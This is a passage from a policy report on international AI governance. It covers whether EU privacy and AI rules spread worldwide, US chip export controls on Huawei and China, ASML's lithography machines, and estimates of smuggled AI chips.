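A small country without AI companies could lose access to chips and markets just because it can't afford a regulator. Trager and colleagues propose that the IAIO monitor companies for any state that asks, while the state keeps the power to punish them. There is a precedent in aviation, where ICAO arranged for experts from Georgia, Turkey, Ukraine and the United States to train officials in Kyrgyzstan after a 2016 audit found problems there.

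Help with inspections removes much of the cost but doesn't give poorer states a say in the rules. O'Keefe thinks the countries that receive benefits should help design them from the beginning. He admits that many people in the global South feel that similar nuclear programmes fell short, and that China may offer technology with fewer conditions. The United States also has a competing offer, a programme to export complete packages of American AI, which GPPi's *What the American AI Exports Program Means for Europe* (2026) describes. If poorer countries can buy what they need without joining, the benefits O'Keefe proposes will have to be generous.

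### A standard to enforce

Governments can't withhold chips over violations of a standard they haven't agreed on. In the dispute over Fable 5, even one government and one developer couldn't agree on how well a model's safeguards must resist bypasses.

O'Keefe suggests starting with tests for specific dangerous abilities before release. If a model can't contribute to a large-scale disaster, each country would deal with it under its own law. There is already some agreement on testing, since the AI Act requires the riskiest models to undergo evaluation and the Finnish and Norwegian statement calls for mandatory testing. There is much less agreement on what a developer must do after a bad result. A first agreement could require the test and a report, and leave the decision about release to national regulators. This rule would be weak but easy to comply with, so smaller threats would be enough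 to enforce it.

### American opposition

President Trump told the UN General Assembly in September that the United States rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI, according to The Canadian Press' *Canada joins calls for stronger oversight of AI* (2026). His science adviser, Michael Kratsios, warned the Security Council the next day that dialogue must not "drift toward global governance". In April, the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, had judged a grand transatlantic agreement on AI unfeasible. The think tank's reasons, listed in Howell's *Pax Silica a vehicle for vassalage* (2026), include unpredictable American trade policy and disagreements over China.

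The US administration does accept narrower deals. The Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026) mentions one between the United States and China on AI incidents. Governments can also move quickly once they want an agreement. For example, 52 of them took about a month to negotiate the convention that founded ICAO. But the Democrats' victory in Congress helps the EU less than it might hope, because the administration still runs foreign policy and export controls.

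China is a further difficulty. O'Keefe leaves open whether membership should be limited to democracies, but he expects the arrangement to be seriously weakened if China builds its own chip industry and stays outside. Inviting China into Pax Silica would be awkward, because Pax Silica aims to reduce dependence on China.

Trager and colleagues suggest that a small club of like-minded states could begin without the others. Its members would trust one another with more information and could agree faster, though states outside would have less reason to accept its standards as legitimate. A club formed from the countries behind the Finnish and Norwegian statement would control access to much of the European market and, through the Netherlands, to ASML's lithography machines. It wouldn't control the supply of Nvidia's chips, and withholding lithography machines would slow new factories but not affect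 chips already in use. In the worked example, such a club could threaten little more than the €9 billion market loss for several years, so it could enforce only a standard that cost the target less than that.

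## Whether companies apply European rules worldwide

If developers can cheaply serve Europe separately, the AI Act protects only Europeans, and a safety rule for the rest of the world would have to come from a home government or a chip supplier. The Act's duties are too new to show whether developers will apply them worldwide, but the GDPR has applied since May 2018, and researchers have measured how companies responded to it.

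### How the GDPR reaches foreign companies

The GDPR's reach depends on where the company is and where its users are. A Spanish shop must follow it even for customers in Peru, and a Peruvian shop must follow it if it targets customers in Spain, for instance by advertising there and quoting prices in euros. The law doesn't apply when the Peruvian shop sells to customers in Peru.

Shortly before the GDPR took effect, Facebook moved about 1.5 billion users in Africa, Asia, Australia and Latin America from the terms of its Irish company to those of its American one. These users would have had GDPR rights if they had remained customers of the Irish company.

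The law also sets conditions for sending personal data out of the EU. The simplest route is an adequacy decision, in which the Commission finds that another country protects data about as well as the EU does. Without one, a company usually signs standard contract clauses with the recipient and checks that local law allows the recipient to follow them. These conditions can bind a company that has no European consumers, such as an Indian payroll firm working for a German employer.

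GDPR fines can reach €20 million or 4% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Under the previous law, national maximums ranged from €12,000 to €600,000. Mayer Brown's *Global Privacy Watchlist* (2026) puts total GDPR fines above €5.88 billion by January 2026. The five largest fines issued by the end of 2025 make up more than half of that total.

| Company | Fine | Date and regulator | Conduct at issue | What the company did |
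|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | €1.2 billion | May 2023, Ireland | Sending Facebook users' data to the United States | Kept sending it, under a new EU-US arrangement that began two months later |
| Amazon | €746 million | July 2021, Luxembourg | Targeted advertising without valid consent | Contested the fine in court |
| TikTok | €530 million | May 2025, Ireland | Giving staff in China access to Europeans' data | Appealed, while continuing to build data centres in Europe |
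| Meta | €405 million | September 2022, Ireland | Exposing children's contact details on Instagram | Had already made young teenagers' new accounts private by default in 2021 |
| Meta | €390 million | January 2023, Ireland | Personalised advertising without a valid legal basis | Asked Europeans to consent or pay for an ad-free version from November 2023 |

The last case had the biggest effect on how a company makes money. Meta launched the choice between consent and payment only in the EU and a few neighbouring countries, not in the United States.

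The fines have also stayed well below the maximum. Meta's record penalty was about 1% of its 2022 revenue. Smaller fines can still have an effect, at least briefly. *Did EU Data Laws Really Rein in Online Tracking?* (Miller, 2025) reports that websites used fewer trackers after France fined Google €50 million in 2019, but that tracking later rebounded.

### What American companies promised American users

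In the spring of 2018, Google and Facebook revised their privacy policies for users everywhere, which looked like the Brussels Effect. To see whether other companies did the same, Frankenreiter's *Cost-Based California Effects* tracked the privacy policies of 693 websites every week from November 2017 to October 2019. Of the 357 that served American users, only 18% rewrote their policies as heavily as Google and Facebook did, and 37% added nothing.

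A longer policy may give users no new rights, so he also had 150 of the American policies checked by hand against nine GDPR requirements, such as the right to have personal data erased. By October 2018, 52 of the 150 met more than half of the requirements for European users, but only 10 did so for Americans.

Some companies that had extended European rights to users elsewhere later withdrew them. In April 2018 Airbnb let any user ask it to erase their data. By January 2019 its policy offered this only "in certain jurisdictions".

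Frankenreiter then tested whether the cost of keeping two versions explained why some companies did treat everyone alike. If it did, websites with many European visitors should have been more likely to use one standard, and very large websites less likely, since a second version costs them less per user. Among the 70 American websites that had strengthened their policies, the share of European visitors made no clear difference, and larger websites were more likely to extend the new rights to Americans. Dating and adult websites, whose customers have obvious reasons to care about privacy, were also more likely to do so.

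Seventy websites is a small sample, but the pattern is consistent with companies trying to protect their reputations or prevent American regulation. Either motive can weaken even if European law stays the same.

Marotta-Wurgler and Davis (2024), in *Filling the Void*, came to nearly the opposite conclusion. They found that 75% of the 177 firms they studied used the same privacy policy on their American and European websites, and judged this consistent with the cost of running different standards within one firm. In an interview for NYU Law's *Catching Spills*, they said the strongest predictor of a firm offering Americans GDPR-style terms was a physical presence in the EU. Marotta-Wurgler suggested that European staff and in-house lawyers may persuade their American colleagues to take the law seriously. Firms were also more willing to offer Americans the terms that cost little.

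The two studies conflict less than they seem to. A single privacy policy can cover both continents but give erasure rights only to Europeans. Comparing documents would count this as one policy, while Frankenreiter's coding would count it as unequal treatment. His standard is also demanding. Two of the nine requirements concern the legal basis for collecting data, a formality of EU law that does little for Americans, and a website that gave Americans four real rights would still meet fewer than half of the requirements. So it is quite possible that most firms use one policy worldwide and that many of those policies keep the best terms for Europeans.

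### What websites did

Web traffic is better evidence of a company's conduct than its privacy policy, which is only a promise. When a page loads, it often contacts outside companies that place advertisements or count visitors, and each contact can pass on personal data. *Regulatory Spillovers and Data Governance* (Peukert, Bechtold and colleagues, 2022) followed 110,706 websites from a year before the GDPR took effect to six months after. The table shows the immediate change in the number of outside domains that websites contacted.

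| Website based in | Audience | Does the GDPR apply? | All outside domains | Domains that set cookies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU | EU | Yes | −7.6% | −10.4% |
| EU | Outside the EU | Yes | −4.9% | −6.5% |
| Outside the EU | EU | Yes | −4.5% | −7.0% |
| Outside the EU | Outside the EU | No | −2.2% | −3.1% |

The bottom row is the evidence for a Brussels Effect, since no law required those websites to change. The effect was small and had disappeared by November 2018, when these websites were contacting more outside domains than before the GDPR. Because the law affected the whole web at once, the study lacks a clean control group, and the evidence that the GDPR caused the change is mainly its timing.

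Yu, Yin and Zimmeck (2026) test more directly whether companies split their services in *Global Web, Local Privacy?* In January 2025, they loaded 525 of the world's most popular websites from servers in ten countries, without clicking on anything, and compared the 420 that loaded everywhere. The average website made 4.8 tracker connections when loaded from Germany and Spain, 9.7 from the other eight countries, and 11.7 from California.

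Both sides of the comparison use the same websites, so differences between companies can't explain the gap. Yu and colleagues caution that they can't prove the law caused it. But of the 72 websites that showed a cookie banner in exactly two of the ten countries, 68 showed it in Germany and Spain, which is hard to explain without the law.

Another 119 websites, or 28%, showed a banner in all ten countries. Yu and colleagues see this as a moderate Brussels Effect, but conclude that EU law works mainly as a "Brussels shield" for people in Europe. The 28% may overstate the effect. Yu and colleagues counted any on-screen notice about data as a banner, and a website may show one to Californians because of California's own privacy law.

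Websites can also buy the tools to keep a separate version for European visitors. In 990 of the 4,200 visits, the website contacted a geolocation service belonging to OneTrust, which sells software for consent banners. Bradford had warned that companies might learn to separate their European operations. OneTrust has worked out how to do this for its customers, which lowers their cost of keeping two versions.

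The traffic studies disagree in large part because they make different comparisons. The study that Miller describes followed 29,735 websites for 32 months and found that tracking grew everywhere, but 14.8% less at EU publishers. It used publishers outside the EU as the baseline, so if the GDPR had reduced tracking there too, the result would understate the law's effect and couldn't reveal the spillover.

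Website size also matters. Peukert and colleagues found that less popular websites made most of the changes, while Frankenreiter found that larger ones were more likely to treat everyone alike. But even the smaller websites in Frankenreiter's sample were big. A website a quarter of the way up his sample had about 22 million visits a month, whereas the median website in Peukert and colleagues' larger study ranked around 159,000th in the world. A minor website may delete a tracker for everyone because it has nobody to build a second version. Large websites can build one, but a few of the largest may choose to treat everyone alike for the publicity.

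### Countries that passed similar laws

The de jure record looks much stronger. In *172 countries with data privacy laws* (2025), legal scholar Graham Greenleaf counts 172 countries with such a law by March 2025. Greenleaf finds that an average of 5.4 countries a year have joined since 2020, compared with 3.3 a year since Sweden passed the first national law in 1973. Simpson's *Notes on the updated Global Privacy Law and DPA Directory* counts 179, but out of 240 jurisdictions, a broader category than countries.

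Neither count shows how many countries copied European rules. At 5.4 a year, only about 27 countries passed their first law in the five years from 2020, so around 145 already had one, most of them from before the GDPR. Many of those older laws resemble the EU's 1995 directive. A count of countries with laws also misses those that rewrite an existing law along European lines. Greenleaf (2025), in *Global data privacy laws 2025*, found that 12 countries passed their first law in 2023 and 2024 and judged, for the first time, that revisions mattered more than new laws.

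The wording of the laws is better evidence. *The Political Economy of Data Protection Laws* (McNicholas and Crum, 2024) compared the texts statistically and found more near-copies of other countries' laws than ever before, but also that laws cluster by region more than they converge on the EU's text. A government may therefore be copying a neighbour that adapted a European law years earlier. Distinctive provisions are easier to trace. *The European model*, by the French data-protection authority CNIL, cites Thailand's law, which includes the GDPR's right to move one's data to another service.

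It is even harder to tell whether countries copy EU rules out of admiration or under pressure. Argentina passed its privacy law in 2000 and received an EU adequacy decision in 2003, according to CEPA. Those dates are equally consistent with a government that wanted easier data transfers and one that wanted a privacy law anyway. *How the Brussels Effect Hinders Innovation in the Global South* (2026), from ITIF, an American think tank critical of EU regulation, argues that economic power drives much of the copying. It quotes Charles Michel, who made a similar point about the sources of EU influence when he was president of the European Council.

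Schwartz (2019) found more bargaining than that account implies. The prospect of an adequacy decision gave the EU leverage, but the EU negotiated with each country separately and applied the adequacy test flexibly. Governments can also split their rules by region. The EU's 2019 adequacy decision for Japan rests on supplementary rules that cover only data arriving from the EU, while Japanese citizens' own data stayed under Japan's ordinary law.

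Similar laws also don't guarantee similar enforcement. South Korea requires consent before tracking, as the EU does. Yet 76% of the popular South Korean websites that Yu and colleagues visited contacted a tracker, and under 2% showed a banner.

Countries probably face less pressure to copy the AI Act than to copy European privacy law. The Act contains nothing like an adequacy decision, so a country that copies it gains no easier access to Europe for its AI companies. Greenleaf's *EU AI Act* gives Chile as an example of a country whose legislature is emulating the Act, but fewer countries will probably copy it than have copied European privacy law.

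### Who signed the code of practice

The AI Act states its duties for general-purpose models in broad terms, so in July 2025 the Commission published a voluntary code of practice that explains how to meet them. It has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The safety chapter applies only to models with systemic risk. Developers who sign it agree to write a safety framework, evaluate models before release and report serious incidents within 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm.

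The Commission's first list of signatories to the code, in August 2025, had roughly two dozen companies, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. xAI signed only the safety chapter. Meta refused to sign, arguing that the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act. No major Chinese developer was on the list.

Meta refused to sign the code but must still comply with the Act. It has to show compliance another way and can expect more questions from the AI Office. The signatures show that most leading American developers would rather comply than leave, which supports the first half of Bradford's argument. They are much weaker evidence for the second half, because a company can sign the code and still treat users outside the EU differently.

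Greenleaf names Anthropic as a company that voluntarily applies the EU's AI rules to its global operations. Anthropic's practice resembles what the code requires, but the timing makes it doubtful that the EU's rules are the reason. Anthropic published its first safety framework in September 2023, OpenAI followed that December and Google DeepMind in May 2024, all before the Act became law. At a summit in Seoul that same month, sixteen companies, including Meta and xAI, promised to write such frameworks. California has required large developers to have them since January 2026. The Act may well make these frameworks harder to abandon, but there is not yet a clear case of a leading developer changing its worldwide safety practice because of the Act.

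### AI products that came late to Europe or not at all

Developers have shown many times that they can treat Europe separately when they release a product.

| Product | What happened | Law or reason involved |
|---|---|---|
| Google's Bard chatbot | Opened in 180 countries in May 2023, but in the EU only in July | Questions from Ireland's privacy regulator under the GDPR |
| Meta's Llama 3.2 image-reading models | The September 2024 licence gave no rights to people or companies based in the EU | Meta had complained of unpredictable European regulation |
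| Apple Intelligence on iPhones | Arrived in the United States in October 2024 and in the EU in March 2025 | The Digital Markets Act, an EU competition law |
| OpenAI's Sora video generator | Opened in the United States in December 2024 and in the EU in February 2025 | OpenAI named no particular law |
| Tencent's HunyuanVideo | The December 2024 licence excluded the EU, Britain and South Korea | The licence gave no reason |

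All of these cases predate the Act's duties on general-purpose models, which began in August 2025, so they can't show how developers respond to a safety rule. They do show that companies can easily limit a release to certain regions. Whether EU law applies depends mostly on where a user is, which a website can estimate from an internet address. Sorting users by nationality, as the US government told Anthropic to do in June 2026, is harder because an internet address doesn't reveal nationality.

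Excluding Europeans from the Llama licence was an easy choice for Meta, which gave the models away and so lost little direct revenue. A company that sells subscriptions in Europe has much more to lose by leaving. Most of the other products in the table reached Europe within a few months.

Regulators can sometimes get a company to change its product, not just delay it. In March 2023 Italy's privacy authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data, and OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in Italy. Four weeks later ChatGPT returned with clearer privacy notices and an age check. Days before that, OpenAI had given users worldwide a setting that kept their conversations out of training, a change the Italian authority had also been pressing for. OpenAI didn't present the setting as a response to Italy, but once it had built the setting, it had little reason not to offer it everywhere.

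### Which AI duties a developer can confine to Europe

The GDPR evidence comes from notices, policies and trackers, which a company can change when a page loads. Some AI duties also cover things a company can change that late, but others apply to the model itself, long before anyone in Europe uses it.

| Duty | Can a developer confine it to Europe? |
|---|---|
| Tell users that they are dealing with AI | Yes, with a location check |
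| Filter certain requests or answers | Yes, but each version of the filter needs its own testing |
| Report serious incidents to the AI Office | The report, yes, but the monitoring that detects incidents usually covers all users |
| Leave certain material out of the training data | Only by training a second model |
| Test a model for dangerous abilities | No, if the same model is on sale elsewhere |
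| Protect a model's weights from theft | No, if the developer uses the same weights everywhere |

Filters are the hardest of these to predict. Anthropic built a classifier to satisfy American officials and runs it for users everywhere, although it could in principle have limited the classifier to some countries. A developer has reason to use one version worldwide if it believes a filter prevents real harm, or if it fears being blamed for harm caused by an unfiltered version. If the filter mostly annoys paying customers, the website studies suggest that developers will soon remove it outside Europe.

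European rules have the best chance of changing what a developer does worldwide when they cover training, testing or security. A duty to test may still change little by itself, because the developer can act on the results in Europe alone. To protect people elsewhere, the EU would need a rule about how developers train the model or keep it secure, and the developer would have to value its European customers enough to follow that rule everywhere.

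## How strongly and how long chip controls bind

American controls on Huawei and China's AI developers give rough evidence of how much a company loses without American chips, how much of its supply the controls block, and how long it needs to find a substitute. ASML's case shows how far the United States can get an ally to apply the same controls.

### Huawei loses its chip supplier

Huawei makes telecoms equipment and phones. The US Commerce Department accused it of evading sanctions on Iran and put it on the Entity List on 16 May 2019, so American suppliers needed a licence to sell to it. But foreign factories could still sell it chips with little American content, and TSMC kept making the processors Huawei designed. Huawei could no longer include Google's apps on new phones, which hurt sales outside China, yet the company's revenue grew by 19% that year.

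BIS closed this gap in two steps. In May 2020 it extended the foreign direct product rule to chips that Huawei designed and foreign factories made with American technology. In August it extended the rule to chips that other companies designed, so Huawei couldn't simply buy a ready-made processor elsewhere. TSMC stopped supplying Huawei in mid-September.

By industry estimates, Huawei shipped about 240 million phones in 2019 and about 35 million in 2021. Its annual reports show the effect on revenue.

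| Year | Total revenue, billion yuan | Revenue from phones and other consumer devices, billion yuan |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 858.8 | 467.3 |
| 2020 | 891.4 | 482.9 |
| 2021 | 636.8 | 243.4 |
| 2022 | 642.3 | 214.5 |
| 2023 | 704.2 | 251.5 |
| 2024 | 862.1 | 339.0 |

Some of the decline in 2021 came from Huawei's sale of Honor, its budget phone brand, in November 2020. Huawei sold Honor because the brand couldn't get parts while Huawei owned it, so the controls caused that loss too. But because Honor's phones stayed on the market under new owners, the figures overstate the damage to Chinese phone makers as a whole.

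In August 2023 Huawei released the Mate 60 Pro, a phone with an advanced processor made by SMIC, China's largest chip manufacturer. Chatham House cites it as an early sign that Chinese companies adapt to controls. Huawei took about three years after losing access to TSMC to sell a phone with a competitive Chinese-made processor, and about four to bring its total revenue back to the 2019 level. Even then, its consumer revenue was 30% lower than in 2020.

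Huawei suffered a heavy loss without accepting American terms, but ZTE, a smaller Chinese rival, gave in within two months. In April 2018 the Commerce Department banned American companies from supplying ZTE, which had stopped its main operations by May. In June it agreed to pay $1 billion, replace its board and admit compliance monitors chosen by the department. ZTE had no time to stockpile supplies and had a list of terms it could accept. Huawei had 16 months between its listing and the loss of TSMC as a supplier, and the listing set out no steps that would reliably get the company removed.

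### The limits on AI chips keep moving

In October 2022 the United States began restricting AI chip exports to China based on how powerful the chips are, regardless of the buyer. Nvidia designed new chips to fit under each limit.

| Date | American decision | Nvidia's best legal data-centre chip for China afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | Requires licences for fast chips that also have fast links to other chips, such as the A100 and H100 | A800, then H800 |
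| October 2023 | Requires licences for the A800 and H800 too | H20 |
| April 2025 | Requires licences for the H20 | Nothing comparable |
| July 2025 | Promises licences for the H20 | H20 |
| January 2026 | Allows case-by-case licences for chips up to roughly the H200 | H200 |

The H800 calculated as fast as the H100 but exchanged data with other chips at less than half the speed. The H20 had only about 15% of the H100's calculating speed, but its memory was faster, so it was still good at running already trained models.

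These chips kept Nvidia's Chinese business large. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* cites estimates that about a million Nvidia chips reached China legally in 2024, while Huawei reportedly made 200,000 of its Ascend 910B. So for the first two and a half years, the controls did more to lower the quality of the chips China bought than to reduce the number.

The October 2022 rule also stopped American companies from supplying tools to Chinese factories that make advanced chips. In December 2024 BIS restricted exports of high-bandwidth memory. According to Epoch AI, Chinese firms had already stockpiled more than 10 million foreign stacks, enough for one to two million of Huawei's chips. Advance warning weakened the control, as it had with Huawei's processors.

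The Trump administration then reversed itself several times. In April 2025 it required licences for the H20, and in May it scrapped a Biden-era rule that would have limited chip exports to most of the world. In July it promised to grant the H20 licences, and in August Nvidia agreed to give the government 15% of its revenue from the licensed sales. In December, after a summit with Xi Jinping, President Trump said he would allow sales of the H200, a much stronger chip.

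By then, the Chinese government had also become an obstacle, restricting imports of the H20 after the United States had allowed them and later doing the same with the H200. American officials were keen to approve sales, and The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* reports that the head of BIS pressed his staff to work faster. Yet *US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but shipments remain minimal* (Li, 2026) found that deliveries were still negligible in July 2026. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) reports that when the first chips arrived in August, Chinese buyers had to keep most of their allowance outside the mainland.

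By early November about 600,000 H200s were in Hong Kong without Chinese import approval, while several large internet companies had obtained about 10,000 each. Ya Libnan's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) adds that Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips to China in the quarter ending 25 October and then stopped shipping them. Colette Kress, Nvidia's interim chief executive at the time, didn't explain the halt or say whether it was permanent. The American licensing policy remains in place.

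The pile of chips in Hong Kong is a serious problem for supply leverage. Chinese companies clearly wanted the H200, so losing it would hurt them a lot. But their own government was willing to make them go without it to reduce China's dependence on American technology. If the United States had offered the chips in return for safety tests, the companies might have agreed and still not received them.

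### How Dutch law came to cover ASML's machines

The United States has had more success getting an ally to restrict chipmaking tools, but it took years. In 2018 the Dutch government gave ASML a licence to send an extreme ultraviolet machine to a Chinese customer. After American officials objected, the Dutch government let the licence lapse in 2019 before ASML had shipped the machine, and ASML has never sent one to China.

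The next dispute was over deep ultraviolet machines, an older technology. The best of these, immersion machines, put a layer of water between the lens and the silicon to print finer patterns. SMIC can use them to make advanced chips by printing a single chip layer in several passes, although this is slower and wastes more chips. After the US issued its rules in October 2022, US officials pressed the Netherlands and Japan to follow. The three governments reached an understanding in January 2023, and the Dutch licence requirement took effect that September.

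| | Dutch law | US law |
|---|---|---|
| Extreme ultraviolet machines | Requires a licence, which the government does not grant for China | Can reach machines with American parts |
| Newer immersion machines | Has required a licence since September 2023 | Leaves licensing to the Dutch |
| Two older immersion models | Has required a licence since September 2024 | Required a licence for certain advanced Chinese factories from November 2023, until the Dutch took over |
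| Servicing | Covers exports of controlled parts and software | Bars Americans from servicing tools in advanced Chinese factories without a licence |

The United States has legal leverage over ASML because the company makes its light sources in San Diego and employs many Americans. It used that leverage to impose its own licence requirement on the older immersion models. The Dutch government regained control ten months later by adopting a similar requirement.

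China's share of ASML's machine sales rose from about 14% in 2022 to about 41% in 2024, partly because Chinese factories were stocking up while they could and partly because ASML was clearing old orders. SMIC's output today depends more on the machines already in China than on those it can't buy.

The MATCH Act would restrict those machines too. EconoTimes' *Dutch Government Pushes Back on Proposed U.S. Limits on China's Access* (2026) says the bill would cover immersion machines and support for equipment already delivered, and would give allies 150 days to align their rules with American ones. ASML would have to stop selling new machines to China and break its contracts to service existing ones, according to Reiners. Lithography machines need spare parts and regular maintenance by engineers, so a servicing ban could gradually reduce Chinese factories' output, which a ban on new sales cannot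 do.

Up to $9 billion of ASML's sales are at risk, according to IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026). The Dutch government formally rejected the US MATCH Act in November on grounds of sovereignty and economic risk (IO+, *Dutch reject US MATCH act over ASML export controls*, 2026). It told Politico that the bill's reach was unacceptable between partners (Stanciuc, *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable*, 2026). Congress has attached the act to the annual defence bill, but Senator Ruben Gallego, a Democrat, thinks it is too broad and could slip to 2027 (IO+, *U.S. law affecting ASML may be postponed until 2027*, 2026).

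Even if the bill passes, Reiners expects President Trump to have room to leave its toughest provisions unenforced, though a later administration could enforce them. The size of the threat to ASML would therefore depend on American politics, much as it did for Anthropic in June 2026.

The Dutch case is good evidence that the United States can extend its controls through an ally, but weaker evidence that it can do so in time. The Dutch rules came eleven months after the American ones, and nearly another year passed before Dutch law covered the older immersion models.

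### How many chips smugglers move

Smugglers had little to gain from evading controls on AI chips until the legal alternatives got worse. In *Written Testimony* to a House committee, Allen reported no public evidence of large-scale smuggling of Nvidia chips before October 2023, when the H800 began to require a licence. Industry sources told him that large operations were under way by early 2024. Later that year, The Information interviewed people in eight smuggling networks, each of which gave evidence of deals worth more than $100 million. When smugglers expected an inspection, they copied the serial numbers of servers already in China onto other machines.

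Nobody can count these chips directly. CNAS (2025), a study by an American think tank, estimated their number from press reports and 132 listings for restricted chips on three Chinese online marketplaces. The server listings that gave the seller's stock averaged about 1,200 chips each. ChinaTalk, a newsletter about Chinese technology, extended the CNAS estimate through 2025.

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates the total in two ways. One starts with chips that, according to indictments and journalists, left legal supply chains, then adjusts for false allegations and undetected cases. The other multiplies the number of sellers in China by how many chips each sells in a year. Both results are in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100s with the same computing speed as the chips counted.

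| Estimate | Period | Median | 90% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS | 2024 | 140,000 chips | 20,000 to 800,000 |
| ChinaTalk | 2024 and 2025 | 452,000 H100-equivalents | 194,000 to 1.3 million |
| Epoch AI | 2024 and 2025 | 660,000 H100-equivalents | 290,000 to 1.6 million |

The three estimates are not independent, because the later two build on CNAS's work. Epoch AI's two methods gave fairly close medians, about 530,000 and 700,000, but they share some cases. The biggest unknown is the share of smuggling that authorities and journalists detect. Epoch AI allows for anything from 10% to 80%, and the implied total varies eightfold across that range.

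Two cases also make up almost 90% of the known total of about 282,000 H100-equivalents. Prosecutors accuse employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting equipment worth $2.5 billion, which Epoch AI counts as about 141,000 H100-equivalents. Megaspeed, a data-centre company in Singapore, accounts for another 111,000. Both figures are based on allegations, not court findings.

Trade records provide some separate evidence of chip smuggling. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Epoch AI considers the gap consistent with more than $3 billion of smuggled chips.

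Epoch AI's median estimate is that smuggled chips made up about a third of the computing power in China at the end of 2025. That is a lot of smuggling, but it doesn't make the controls worthless. The smuggled chips provided only about 3% of the world's computing power, and buyers pay more for them and can't rely on the manufacturer for support.

### The Megaspeed case

Megaspeed had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors by November 2025, but Nvidia's checks of Megaspeed's sites accounted for only about 86,000, according to Bloomberg reporting that Epoch AI cites. The estimate above is based on the missing 50,000. Investigators suspect that Megaspeed helped move the chips to China.

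The US government had been looking into the company for some time. The Express Tribune's *US confirms probing Megaspeed over chip exports* (2026) gives the dates from a joint statement by the Commerce and Justice departments:

- In 2024 the Commerce Department opened an investigation.
- In May 2025 it asked Nvidia for records of its sales to Megaspeed.
- In June 2025 Nvidia stopped selling to the company, and federal agents inspected its site in Singapore.
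- The Justice Department then took over the criminal investigation, which the government confirmed publicly in November 2026.

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has accused the Commerce Department of ignoring reports about Megaspeed. Singapore and Malaysia have stepped up their own investigations, and Tom's Hardware's *Malaysia and Singapore step up Nvidia AI chip probes* reports charges against a Chinese national over 917 smuggled servers.

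If the suspicions are right, Megaspeed received tens of thousands of restricted chips before the supplier cut it off. A safety condition in a chip licence would fail in the same way if the buyer could move the chips to someone who had not agreed to the condition.

### Compute that Chinese companies rent abroad

Smuggling estimates leave out the chips that Chinese companies rented in foreign data centres. Renting them was mostly legal until BIS restricted it in November 2026. Cloud providers don't publish how much they rented out. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* estimates the amount at between 670,000 and 9 million H100-equivalents. The lower figure is about as large as Epoch AI's median estimate of smuggling.

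ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimates China's total at about 2.7 million H100-equivalents by adding up chip shipments, smuggling, Chinese production and estimated use of Western clouds. A second ChinaTalk analyst estimated how much compute China's AI services need and got 2.8 million. The analysts didn't share their figures beforehand, so the match is mildly reassuring, though the second analyst admits that both could be wrong, with errors that happen to cancel.

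Without knowing how much compute Chinese companies rented, it's impossible to say what share of their supply the earlier controls blocked. The ownership checks in the November rule may produce better data.

### What Huawei can make in 2026

Huawei's best AI chip this year, the Ascend 950DT, does about half as many calculations per second as the H100, which Nvidia began shipping in 2022. Epoch AI expects Huawei to make about 1.5 million AI chips in 2026, nearly twice as many as in 2025, and Nvidia to make 5.9 million. Because Nvidia's chips are much faster, Huawei's output would equal about 880,000 H100s and Nvidia's about 23 million.

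The Hudson Institute, an American think tank that supports the controls, cites a lower estimate from the Institute for Progress, which expects Huawei to produce about 1 to 2% as much AI computing capacity as the United States this year.

Much of Huawei's production still depends on foreign parts. A teardown of its leading 2025 chip, the Ascend 910C, found processors made by TSMC and memory from South Korea. Epoch AI breaks down Huawei's 2026 output by the probable source of the memory.

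| Chip | Units in 2026 | Likely memory |
|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | 750,000 | Slower memory that Chinese firms can make |
| Ascend 910C | 430,000 | Stockpiled or smuggled foreign high-bandwidth memory |
| Ascend 950DT | 240,000 | Chinese high-bandwidth memory |
| Ascend 950DT | 80,000 | Smuggled high-bandwidth memory |

About a third of the chips therefore need foreign memory that Huawei can no longer buy legally, and Epoch AI expects the stockpile to run out this year. *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* (Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, 2025) had already identified memory as the bottleneck. The two sources aren't fully independent, because Epoch AI bases its forecast of Chinese memory production on figures from SemiAnalysis, Patel and Kourabi's firm.

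Epoch AI doesn't expect Huawei to catch up with Nvidia by 2030. Even if China's memory industry grew eighteenfold from the end of 2026, Huawei would make 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents in 2030, less than a fifth of what Nvidia is expected to make in 2028. The forecast assumes that China still can't make advanced lithography machines by then. It would be too pessimistic about Huawei if a Chinese company managed to build one, or if developers found ways to reduce the amount of fast memory they need.

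Huawei's largest known AI data centre, in Inner Mongolia, has an estimated capacity of 81,000 H100-equivalents, up from 19,000 in June 2025. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) based this estimate on satellite images of the buildings and cooling towers. The site still has only 7% of the capacity of the world's largest AI data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee.

The Ascend 950DT is a better substitute for Nvidia's B300 in running models than in training them. If the Ascend costs $20,000 and the B300 costs $40,000, the B300 does about 3.4 times as many calculations per dollar, but the two have the same memory speed per dollar. Memory speed often limits how fast a model can answer users. American leverage may therefore weaken sooner over running models than over training them.

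DeepSeek's experience fits this. It tried to train its R2 model on Huawei chips but couldn't complete a training run, even with help from Huawei's engineers, so it went back to Nvidia. Its V4 model, released in preview in April 2026, runs on Huawei's Ascend chips, and Reuters reported that Huawei chips were used for some of the training. Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims* points out that "training" can mean the expensive first stage or the much cheaper adjustments afterwards, and that Huawei didn't specify which stage used its chips.

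### How far Chinese models trail

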